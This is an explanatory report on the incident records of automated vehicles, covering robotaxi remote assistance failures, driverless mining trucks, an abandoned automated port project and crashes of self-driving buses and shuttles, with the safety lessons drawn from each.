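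### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits at the junction for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above the usual number and answers slowed, so some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service and worked faster to park its cars or recall them to the depot. It had already begun recalling cars at about 3 pm because of power cuts at its own facilities.

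In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the others, people had to retrieve it.

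The county's transport authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 retrievals, which agrees with the filing. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, not cars. According to SFCTA's account of a hearing in March 2026, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case the city waited almost an hour for a response from Waymo.

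The cars could handle the junctions themselves. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and had not adapted them to a larger fleet. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the incident showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff.

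Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when the company would increase its capacity.

A power cut on a 5 km bus line would raise the same few questions repeatedly. An operator could decide once how buses should cross each dark junction, and could hold the other buses at stops, where passengers can get off. But buses on one line follow each other in the same lane, so the first one to get stuck may block the rest. Robotaxis blocked other robotaxis in San Francisco, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that remote staff may have to free particular vehicles first. That is hard if the system treats every request for help separately.

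### When the connection drops

On 31 March 2026 at least 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped across Wuhan, some of them in the middle of the road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger on an elevated ring road whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The passenger repeatedly called customer service and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". Videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, although the police reported no injuries.

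Baidu had not explained the cause when Wang wrote. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the link between the cars and the company's servers had probably failed, and said the cars should ideally have pulled over. The American companies Waymo and Aurora both say their vehicles can pull over safely without remote help.

Pulling over is harder for a vehicle that already needed remote help. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses roadworks as an example. The automated system isn't designed for roadworks, so a remote operator guides the vehicle through them. If the connection fails halfway, the only system left to stop the vehicle safely is the one that could not handle the roadworks.

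Braking in a straight line is not a good substitute. In an earlier simulation, several of the same researchers varied how hard a remotely driven car braked on an urban road and how fast the driver behind reacted. They concluded that this fallback could be unsafe because it risks a rear-end collision.

Many operators choose where to allow remote help by measuring the mobile network. Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a connection, since it depends on masts and network traffic that the operator doesn't control. They propose a separate ODD for remote operation, which would allow remote assistance or remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. A dedicated on-board system would bring the vehicle to that condition, and the ODD for remote operation would extend exactly as far as that system works.

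The critical moment for the town bus is when it passes the van. At 10 km/h, it needs about 16 seconds and 45 metres to pull out, pass and return. If every bus in the fleet of thirty does this once an hour, the buses together spend 320 hours a year partly in the oncoming lane. If each bus loses its connection once in 20 hours of driving, a bus will lose it while passing a van about 16 times a year. Under the proposal, the bus may pass only if its own system can finish the manoeuvre or pull back safely.

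The rule also means that an operator couldn't rely on remote staff to take a bus wherever its own software fails. The safe-stop system would have to work there too, and building one for difficult places may be nearly as hard as building the full driving system. Brettin and colleagues leave the design of that system open and illustrate their idea with a worked example, not a test vehicle. One of them works for Vay, a company that drives cars remotely, so the proposal's criticism of remote driving comes partly from within the industry.

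On a closed site, a truck can usually stop wherever it is, so remote staff could help it almost anywhere. On a high street, the ODD for remote operation might include a parked van but exclude roadworks with people in the lane.

### Wrong answers

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation, and the car did. It then sent a prompt to a remote agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), whose findings are preliminary.

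The car was acting correctly until the agent's answer made its behaviour worse. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, so the agent's mistake was not unusual. Distance had little to do with it either, because the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to a stationary car. The senator's office criticises Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, citing the longer delay and the lack of American driving licences.

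All seven companies that answered the senator said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can do this when it can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. It can't do so reliably when it requested help because it couldn't interpret something. The on-board check therefore protects the town bus if an operator overlooks an oncoming car, but not if the operator misreads a police officer's signal.

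Even careful operators will make mistakes with enough requests. If thirty buses each send one request an hour, operators will handle about 72,000 a year. If they get one in 1,000 wrong, the buses will receive 72 wrong answers a year. Developers could require a second person to confirm the few answers that the bus can't check. This might also have helped in Hong Kong, where a staff bus hit an aircraft tractor after a duty officer gave a mistaken instruction.

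### Watching and waiting

A control-room job can be too quiet as well as too busy. In an experiment published in 1948 by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more after the first half-hour. An operator who monitors three buses and is busy 10% of the time spends the other 54 minutes of each hour watching in a similar way, and may be slow to notice an important event.

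Operators who respond only to the vehicle's requests, as Waymo's do, avoid this long watch, but nobody will notice a problem that the vehicle fails to detect. The operators also have to understand an unfamiliar street within seconds. This would be easier on a bus line, where they can learn all 5 km of the route and see the same junctions every day.

Companies set different working hours for their remote agents. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes, plus half an hour for lunch. Its agents work shifts of eight and a quarter hours but spend just under seven at their screens, so covering a post takes about a fifth more staff time than the timetable shows. Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts, with three or four days on and then three or four off. Tesla limits active work to about seven and a half hours and uses software that detects inattention. Waymo and Motional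 measure how well their agents perform but don't give the results in their letters, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement works best.

### Does frequent help mean a vehicle isn't level 4?

The seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff help the vehicles. His office argues that a frequent need for human help undermines the companies' claims about autonomy, and that the public should know the numbers. The companies reply that the vehicle does all the driving and that remote advice is an extra safety measure. Waymo also cites a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that Waymo's remote agents assist and do not drive.

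Under SAE's definitions, a level 4 vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself but may still need help to finish its trip, so the number of requests for help doesn't determine its level. A bus that requests help at every parked van is level 4 if it waits safely behind the van when nobody answers, but a bus that needs an answer while moving to avoid a crash is not, even if this happens only once a year. Aurora applies the same test to its trucks when it says that a missing answer should not affect their safety.

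The number of requests can also reflect caution. Stavanger's bus needs permission for every overtaking manoeuvre, however well its software could judge the gap, and Waymo's requests at dark traffic signals came from a company rule. If Stavanger dropped its rule, requests would fall immediately without any improvement in the bus.

But the companies' argument is incomplete. In Austin, the agent decided whether the car would obey a traffic law, which is part of driving. In San Francisco, each car waited as designed, and together they held up an ambulance. Regulators could therefore ask operators for evidence of how often a vehicle acts on an answer it can't check, and of what the whole fleet does when nobody answers its requests for ten minutes. A bus company can test the fleet's response by leaving requests unanswered during a trial with safety drivers on board.

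## What do the incident records of mines, ports and airports show?

Ports have used driverless vehicles for longer than mines have, but the public record of incidents is much fuller for mines. Driverless haul trucks, the large dump trucks that carry ore and waste rock out of open pits, entered commercial use in Chile and Australia in 2008. By July 2026 there were 5,684 worldwide, 3,843 of them in China, according to GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). That count includes trucks that are equipped to drive themselves but may not do so yet. In 2025 Mining Technology expected the fleet to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but the fleet passed that number within a year.

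### How a driverless mine works

A mine sets up an autonomous zone and controls who enters it. Fortescue, an Australian iron ore company, told Australia's Mining Monthly in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* that it admits only trained staff in specially fitted vehicles. Each fitted vehicle reports its position to a central system, which draws a safety bubble around it. An autonomous truck brakes if a bubble overlaps its path. Drivers of water carts, graders and pickups in the zone have a screen showing the stretch of road assigned to each truck. Vehicles without this equipment can enter only with an escort that has it.

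The trucks follow roads that staff have drawn in the software. A controller, on site or in a distant city, may look after about 25 of them. If a truck loses its data connection, it stops.

People still work inside a mine's autonomous zone. No manufacturer has successfully automated loading, so an operator sits in the excavator that fills the trucks, and other workers water the roads and clear fallen rock. In this respect, a mine is more like a port where driverless trucks share lanes with human drivers than a yard of guided vehicles.

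### The Western Australian record

In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, written for the American research institute NIOSH, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) found detailed incident records only in Australia after a worldwide search. Western Australia's regulator publishes short summaries of incidents that mines have to report, including many without injuries. Between January 2010 and May 2021, 53 of these incidents involved driverless haul trucks. In 18 cases, a vehicle with a driver moved into a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. Ten trucks lost their grip on wet roads, and ten incidents began with a mechanical or electrical failure. The others included a lightning strike and an employee accidentally switching a truck to manual control.

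In August 2014, a driverless truck collided with a water cart on a night shift at Jimblebar, a BHP iron ore mine. A controller had directed the truck to turn right and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator. The intersection was in the software, but nobody had signposted or marked it on the ground. The cart's driver was coming the other way, realised too late where the truck was going, and tried to swerve. The truck detected the cart in its path but could not stop in time from about 40 km/h. The driver received minor injuries.

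WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the incident to the way the mine planned and assigned roads in its control system. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of it. Given these causes, an inexpensive remedy is to mark a new intersection on the ground and tell drivers about it before releasing it in the software.

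The second crash happened in February 2019 at Christmas Creek, a Fortescue mine, where a driverless truck reversed at low speed into a parked one, also driverless. No one was injured. According to a newspaper account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the truck had stopped when the Wi-Fi failed. When the signal returned, its lidar detected the truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed anyway. *Not so autonomous* reports that Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reply that there was clearly an error of some kind, and they are right, since a truck that reverses into an obstacle it has detected is not working as it should. The regulator's one-line summary gives neither a cause nor a remedy.

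A month later, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in a sudden rainstorm. The empty truck lost grip and slid into the path of a loaded one, and they hit at 14 and 27 km/h. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed so quickly, according to ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines*. The regulator issued an improvement notice that required adequate controls until it had finished its review. The state's code of practice had only a general statement about suspending operations in such weather, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP’s Jimblebar hub*. Eleven months later, after rain at an open pit that the regulator's summary does not name, a driverless truck hit the back of another on a ramp.

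### Why wet roads are hard

A truck driver who notices rain slows down and warns colleagues, but the driverless trucks at the Jimblebar mine could not detect a wet road and depended on staff to set a lower speed limit. The person setting the limit may also be dealing with a network failure or a broken-down machine.

Grip matters most on the ramps into a pit, where gravity cancels part of the braking. In July 2017 an empty truck was driving down a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels began to slide, probably because a water cart had wetted the road too much. If the tyres could brake at 0.3 g on level ground, a truck at that speed on that ramp would stop in about 50 metres. If water halved the grip, the truck would need more than 300 metres. With slightly less grip than that, it would not stop until it reached the bottom or hit something.

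The 2017 truck slowed to 9 km/h within its lane, then left its programmed path, which triggered emergency braking, and it slid into the bank of earth at the side of the road. In a similar case in 2016, a truck stayed in its lane for about 45 metres after a first slide, then strayed again, braked hard, slid another 20 metres and stopped 4 metres outside the lane. Stopping a truck when something goes wrong works only if the road is good enough to stop on. Pascoe and colleagues, whose analysis of Jimblebar's records is summarised by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, found that lost network connections often made trucks brake at once and slide out of their lanes.

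### Restarting after a stop

Stopping an autonomous truck when it loses its signal protects people only until the truck moves again. In December 2019, a trailer providing wireless coverage failed at a Western Australian mine, and two trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to drive them away manually.

The trucks were still connected but had stopped because the system was holding them outside the safety bubbles around nearby vehicles that had lost their connection. Staff believed that no truck in the area could resume driving by itself, so they deactivated the disconnected vehicles one by one. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble disappeared and both trucks carried out their previous command. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward while the operators were boarding. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear as the truck drove past.

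According to *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator, the trucks were in "exception mode", in which a truck is stationary but not safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed their mode, but the operators did not look at the lights, and the trucks did not detect the people climbing aboard. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable on the ground. It also asked mines to assess the risk before letting staff override safety controls, and to consider moving stalled trucks remotely.

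A similar incident happened in August 2023 at Goonyella, a coal mine in Queensland. Communications failed, and an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab. As the operator was climbing back in, the connection returned, and a truck waiting to be loaded reversed into the excavator's arm. No one was injured. The state's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. In its *Coal Periodical October 2023* (2023), the Queensland regulator, RSHQ, asked other mines what they do when they restart after an outage.

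Reversing is another risk. People in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the trucks are poor at detecting obstacles behind them. At both Christmas Creek and Goonyella, a truck reversed after an outage into something that a human driver would probably have checked for.

A truck that a person restarts can also cause a crash. In October 2018 a worker started a stalled truck on a ramp and drove it by hand into the path of a passing driverless truck. The system did not immediately broadcast the restarted truck's position, so the passing truck received no signal that it had moved. Nothing in the cab warned the worker of the delay.

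### Workers with permission to be there

In the most common type of incident in the Western Australian record, a vehicle with a driver got in a truck's way. Most of these incidents involved staff who were allowed to be in the zone, and some of them were looking at the screen that is meant to keep them safe. In 2015, a driver approaching an intersection zoomed out on the display to find a truck's path, then looked up to see the truck's headlights turning towards the vehicle. The two vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. In 2019, a water cart driver dazzled by a floodlight misread a truck's position on the map and stopped 3 metres from it.

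Drivers' confidence in the trucks may also lead to incidents. In January 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection within 10 metres of a truck that had braked for it, and the driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver relied on the truck to stop. The truck might not have been able to stop on a wet road.

A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 shows that a safety rule may not protect people if nothing enforces it. A trainee at a remote workstation was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers, which push earth back and forth in parallel slots. An excavator with an operator on board was working behind them. Drivers were supposed to stay out of any slot in use, but no collision avoidance system was running. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one bulldozer, the excavator moved into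 another's slot. That bulldozer reversed into the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres against the rock face, and hit it several more times as it continued towards its programmed position. The bulldozer stopped after 14 seconds, and the excavator's operator was unhurt.

NSW Resources' investigation report, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator*, found that heaps of excavated material had limited the operator's view of the bulldozers. The operator and the trainee had talked but not established where all three machines were, and the mine had trained its workers inconsistently in the latest procedures.

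### Are driverless mines safer?

Haight and Burgess-Limerick collected three comparisons, all from company data:

| Who computed it | What they counted | Before automation or at sites with drivers | Driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues, from BHP records | Haul truck incidents per million hours at Jimblebar | 590 in fiscal 2014 | 51 in fiscal 2018 |
| BHP | Collisions at Jimblebar and at its other mines | The comparison group | 75% fewer |
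| Rio Tinto | Near misses per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 |

At Rio Tinto's rates, a fleet of 100 trucks that each work 7,000 hours a year would have about two near misses a year if the trucks had drivers, and one every five years if they were driverless.

None of these figures is an injury rate. Jimblebar may have improved for other reasons between 2014 and 2018, and Rio Tinto's driverless sites are mostly in Australia, so they may differ from its other sites in ways besides automation. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, a 2024 white paper from the University of Queensland, also concludes that the collision risk is markedly lower, but it relies on the same Jimblebar analysis. Still, three comparisons with different methods all show a large fall, and only a very large bias could reverse a tenfold difference.

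Part of the benefit of driverless trucks is that no driver is in the cab when something goes wrong. In January 2018 lightning struck a driverless truck, and a tyre exploded and damaged the empty cab. In May 2018 another slid on a wet ramp, turned through 90 degrees and rolled onto the side with the cab, which was also empty. Mines where people drive the trucks still have fatal crashes, most recently in July 2026, when a haul truck and a pickup collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland and the pickup's passenger died. RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) gives no cause yet.

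### A port that gave up

The best-documented port incidents come from Auckland, New Zealand, where the port company tried to automate some of its straddle carriers, tall machines that lift a container between their legs and drive away with it.

In November 2020 an automated carrier weighing about 70 tonnes at Auckland's port went straight instead of turning left, crossed a low retaining wall and hit a container. A spokesperson told RNZ (*Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback*) that the control system had become overloaded and that nobody had been in danger. Three months later a stack of containers toppled and jammed under a carrier. The dockworkers' union, MUNZ (2021), blamed software that allowed 40-foot containers to be stacked on 20-foot ones. The union opposed the project, so its account may be biased.

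On 17 June 2021, a software fault caused an automated carrier at Ports of Auckland to drive the container it was holding into a stacked one. The company said the geofence around the automated area had kept people out of danger, but it suspended automated work because a repeat might put someone at risk (Port Technology, *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations*). By then the system had handled more than 100 ships, though its speed and reliability were still below expectations (1News, *Ports of Auckland’s automation dream revised*, 2021). The port abandoned the project in 2022, when it was more than two years late (Port Strategy, *Auckland pulls plug on automation*).

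The automated carriers damaged containers and lost the port money, but the port's worst accident in those years involved a straddle carrier with a driver. It fell over during a U-turn in August 2018, and the driver later died in hospital. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Ports of Auckland sentenced following 2018 fatality* says that the port had not introduced safe procedures despite an alarmingly high rate of tip alarms, which sounded when drivers took corners too fast. One death cannot establish a rate, but an automated carrier does not need a driver on board.

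A fence can also give workers false confidence. In January 2013 a worker at a Canadian concrete plant walked through an alarmed gate into a fenced area to straighten some trays. Before he could leave, an automated forklift arrived with a stack of slabs and crushed him, causing serious injuries, according to WorkSafeBC's *Worker seriously injured when struck by automated forklift*. A mechanic in an automated container yard faces the same danger if the vehicles keep running, so terminals close part of the yard before sending anyone in.

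### Why is so little public?

Western Australia is unusual because mines there must report dangerous events even when nobody is hurt, and the regulator publishes summaries. Elsewhere, workplace safety law usually focuses on deaths and serious injuries. American employers, for example, must report a death or a hospital admission to the workplace regulator, but a driverless truck that dents a container may appear only in the company's own files. Since 2021, American companies have also had to report many crashes of automated vehicles on public roads, including some without injuries, but those rules don't cover fenced terminals.

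Aviation investigators mainly look into accidents and serious incidents in the operation of aircraft. If a baggage tractor hits a van and no aircraft is involved, the airport may handle it internally, so the record of known cases is patchy. According to press reports, the collision in which a staff bus hit an aircraft tractor in Hong Kong was the second of its kind at that airport. The figures on interventions at Haneda come from the airline ANA. Neither source is an independent investigator, and an airport that reports no incidents may have had none or may not have disclosed them.

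Publicity also distorts what is known about port incidents. Auckland's failures are well known partly because the city's council owns the port, the union campaigned against automation and newspapers followed the dispute. *Lessons in Failure Automation at the Port of Auckland*, by the union federation ITF, describes "several major crashes" and repeated suspensions. The same faults at a private terminal might have left almost no public record.

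The mining record has gaps too. The Western Australian summaries end in May 2021, when the world had roughly a seventh as many driverless trucks as it has now. Two-thirds of today's fleet is in China. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 American mining incidents from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment, but this may be due more to how few such machines American mines had than to their safety.

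### Which part of a closed site protects people?

| Cause | Cases | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Poor detection behind reversing trucks; trucks that did not detect people boarding | Sensors that cover all sides, including close to the vehicle |
| Communications | Outages at Christmas Creek, Goonyella and the mine with the failed trailer | A backup network, and a check that the area is clear before any restart |
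| Ground conditions | Slides on wet ramps, including the 2019 Jimblebar collision | Automatic speed limits when it rains, and less watering |
| Procedures | The unmarked intersection at Jimblebar; the worker restarting a truck on a ramp | Check that the software, the ground and the staff agree before vehicles move |
| People entering the zone | The excavator at Wilpinjong; the worker among the concrete slabs | Gates and bubbles that stop the machines, in place of rules alone |

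Most of the crashes had more than one of these causes. At Goonyella, for example, the outage would have been harmless if someone had been required to confirm that the operator was back in the cab.

No member of the public was hurt in any of these cases, so the fences worked as intended. The people in danger were a water cart driver, excavator operators, a maintenance worker and two employees sent to recover trucks, all of whom had reasons to be there. Tracking helped where both vehicles carried the equipment and there was room to brake, but it did not help a person on foot, because the system did not track people on foot.

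The strongest protection was that no one was near the vehicle. A truck could roll over, or a 70-tonne carrier could cross a wall, and the company lost only equipment and time. A bus line cannot use this protection because it carries passengers.

Staff who walk up to a stalled bus or baggage tractor are in the same position as the two operators in Western Australia. Japan's draft airport rules call for both a warning light and an emergency stop button. The Australian trucks also had lights, but nobody looked at them. The button is the better safeguard, provided that staff press it before they do anything else and the vehicle cannot move again until someone beside it releases the button.

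## What do the incident records of automated buses and shuttles show?

Automated buses and shuttles carry people through ordinary traffic, so their operators cannot protect people as mines do, by leaving the cab empty and fencing off the site. Even so, most of the known crashes happened below 30 km/h and hurt few people. Other drivers caused many of them by running into a bus that had slowed or stopped. In other cases the automated system steered into a kerb, a wall or a tree, or braked so hard that a passenger fell. Some of the worst injuries happened while a staff member was driving manually.

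Japan and Sweden have unusually detailed public records. Japanese councils announce incidents as minor as a scraped kerb, and Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, releases operators' incident reports on request. Fewer known cases elsewhere may only mean that operators there publish less.

### Hit by someone else

On 8 November 2017 a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas carried passengers for the first time, on a 1 km loop with only right turns. A lorry ahead was reversing into an alley. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada*, the shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, as designed. The attendant pressed the emergency stop button just before it came to rest. The lorry kept reversing while the attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and 11 seconds later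 its front tyre struck the shuttle. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away to leave room. It found that the attendant contributed by not being in a position to take manual control. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the hand-held controller, which also worked the horn, was stored in a closed compartment. A bus driver would have sounded the horn and could probably have backed away in the 11 seconds available. The shuttle was programmed to stop before an obstacle but had no rule for one that kept approaching. The operator, Keolis, later told attendants to keep the controller within reach for the whole trip.

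Some of the Swedish cases would probably have happened to any bus. At Lindholmen in Gothenburg in June 2021, a pickup reversed out of a parking space into a shuttle that was driving itself at 16 km/h. The pickup's driver accepted responsibility, according to *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle* in The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots. In Barkarby, near Stockholm, a car drove into a bus in September 2020 (The Machine Record's *An inattentive driver drove into a Nobina self-driving bus in Barkarby*), and six months later another car hit a bus parked at a stop (The Machine Record's *A driver who was not watching behind*).

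Collisions from behind are harder to judge, because an automated bus may brake when the driver following it doesn't expect it to. In January 2025 a regular bus carrying about 20 people hit the back of a self-driving bus that was turning left at a junction in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. Nobody was hurt, and the city reported a broken rear window and damage to the bodywork. The best-documented collision of this kind happened in Gothenburg.

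### Gothenburg

Västtrafik, the public transport authority for the Gothenburg region, wanted to try a self-driving bus in the centre of a large city. Vy ran the same Karsan model that it uses in Stavanger, with Adastec's automated driving system. Traffic on the originally planned route proved too complex for the system. An incident on the street Underåsgatan, during a test drive on that route in October 2025, led to a damage claim and to questions about replacing a lidar mount. Vy's report to the regulator does not describe the incident, according to The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg*.

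The organisers moved the trial to a 2.6 km route between Gustaf Adolfs Torg and Chalmers technical university. The bus drove there without passengers from March 2026. The Swedish Transport Agency had approved the trial with passengers until 31 July 2027, RTÉ reported.

Passengers boarded Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg on 25 May, and about an hour after the first departure a tram ran into the back of it. The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises Vy's internal investigation, which Transportstyrelsen released on 26 November. The bus was driving itself along Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way, and the safety driver braked lightly. When the tour bus came near the centre line, the automated system braked hard, and the bus went from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. The tram was following about 12 metres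 behind at 28 km/h, and it was still doing about 22 km/h when it hit the bus. Nobody was seriously hurt, although some passengers went to hospital to be checked.

The braking was less extreme than "hard" suggests. Stopping from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds means an average deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, or 0.27 g, which is below the 0.3 g limit that Japan's ministry once set for buses carrying passengers. The peak may have been higher. A tram has more trouble braking this quickly because its steel wheels grip steel rails less well than tyres grip a road.

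Suppose the gap was 12 metres when the bus began to brake. The bus travelled almost 11 metres before it stopped, so the tram had about 23 metres in which to stop. If the tram driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the tram would have travelled nearly 12 metres before it slowed, and would have had to brake at about 2.7 metres per second squared over the remaining 11. That is an emergency stop for a tram and could throw its standing passengers. With a gap of 24 metres, the tram could have braked at half that rate.

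Vy concluded in its report that the tram probably did not keep enough distance, but that the bus's hard braking may have disrupted the traffic. Karsan blamed the tram. Its preliminary view was that the automated system had followed its safety protocols throughout, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026). Both companies had an interest in the outcome, but Vy also admitted that its risk assessments had already identified this kind of traffic situation. The main precaution was for the safety driver to take control, which the driver did not do.

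The driver probably couldn't have done much better. A light press on the brake was a sensible response to an oncoming vehicle. To prevent the hard stop, the driver would have had to guess that the system would react too strongly and take over before it did. This precaution works only if drivers know in advance which situations the system handles badly.

Transportstyrelsen revoked the permit, as Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported on 3 July. The agency stressed that the crash was not the only reason. During the approval process, it had already found problems with how the bus behaved in some situations and with the safety driver's ability to intervene. Vy had made several changes, but the agency took the crash as evidence that the risks remained. It could therefore find the trial unsafe even if the tram driver was at fault.

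By September, Västtrafik had ended this part of the project. Its project leader, Per Nyrenius, told the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten that city-centre traffic was too complex for the current technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. Västtrafik hoped to continue testing in another form.

Norway had cleared the same model to run without a safety driver only weeks before the Gothenburg crash, after four years of tests in Stavanger. Staunstrup (2026) pointed out this contrast in *Norge blir först i Europa med förarlös buss*. The vehicle and the operator were the same in both cities. The main differences were the streets, which the bus shared with trams in Gothenburg, and how long it had been tested on them.

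### When the bus hits something

On 29 August 2025 a bus drove into a roadside tree in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, on the seventh day of a nine-day trial. Twelve seated passengers and three staff were on board. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government found that the bus was driving itself at about 20 km/h when it suddenly turned left, and that it hit the tree at about 10 km/h. Three people received minor injuries.

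The automated system steers towards a target position that moves along the route ahead of the bus. According to The Machine Record's *A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial*, a design fault made the system use a target from 22 seconds earlier. At 20 km/h the bus covers about 120 metres in that time, so it was steering towards a point far behind it. A function that limits sharp steering did not act because the bus was going too slowly, and the collision avoidance function did not activate. A safety driver was on board, but if the tree was 5 metres away, the driver had little more than a second to react.

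The fault had been in the software since development, and engineers could reproduce it in simulation. The bus model already had level 4 approval. Driving a short route had not exposed the fault earlier because the fault depended on the order in which the software read its data, not on anything in the street. Tokyo's measures to prevent a repeat include a collision avoidance function that works independently of the main system, a limit on sudden steering, and training for safety drivers before a trial starts.

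Four smaller accidents in Japan in 2026 also involved a vehicle that was slightly in the wrong place:

| Place and date | What the vehicle hit | What is known of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shin-Kiba, Tokyo, 27 February | Kerb of the central reservation, with a front wheel | Unclear at first whether the system or the driver was steering |
| Komatsu, 13 May | Kerb in a station bus bay, with the front left of the body | The system's steering responded late |
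| Kinosaki Onsen, 9 November | Stone wall beside the road | The bus steered left to avoid an oncoming lorry |
| Higashiomi, 22 November | Roadside sign | The cart drifted about a metre from its route |

Nobody was hurt in any of them, and all four vehicles had a member of staff on board. The city of Komatsu found the delayed steering in the vehicle's log the day after the accident. According to the city's later report, staff inspected the steering from wheel to tyre and then recreated the manoeuvre, first at the depot and then at the station. A small delay matters in a tight bend. If a bus at 10 km/h starts to turn half a second late, it travels 1.4 metres too far before turning and, unless it corrects itself, finishes a quarter-turn 1.4 metres off its line.

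On its first day with passengers in a hot-spring resort, the Kinosaki bus detected a large lorry and moved over for it, but scraped a stone wall, according to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*. A careful driver on a narrow street might have stopped and let the lorry pass. The cart in the Higashiomi accident follows a wire buried in the road, according to The Machine Record's *A city-operated autonomous cart vehicle in Higashiomi, Shiga, struck a roadside sign*. The accident is surprising because this method is supposed to make straying unlikely.

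Eiheiji's carts use similar guidance. In October 2023, five months after they began running at level 4, one of them touched a bicycle left beside the path. The cart had no driver, and nobody was hurt. It stayed on course, but its detection system had not been trained on enough bicycles without riders to recognise this one in time. The service did not resume until March 2024. The path was only 2 km long and closed to cars, but the system was still not prepared for every object on it.

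### Falls inside the bus

In February 2020, two weeks after a shuttle service opened in Columbus, Ohio, a passenger slid off a seat onto the floor when the EasyMile shuttle made an emergency stop from about 11 km/h. A slight deviation in the steering had triggered the stop, and nothing was in the way. The passenger had minor injuries.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, responded by suspending passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states. It allowed them to carry passengers again from May 2020, once EasyMile had added seat belts and warnings about sudden stops. NHTSA could act so quickly because the shuttles, like Navya's in Las Vegas, did not meet American vehicle standards and were in the country under temporary permits. In Las Vegas, the city and the sponsor had asked passengers to wear seat belts from the start.

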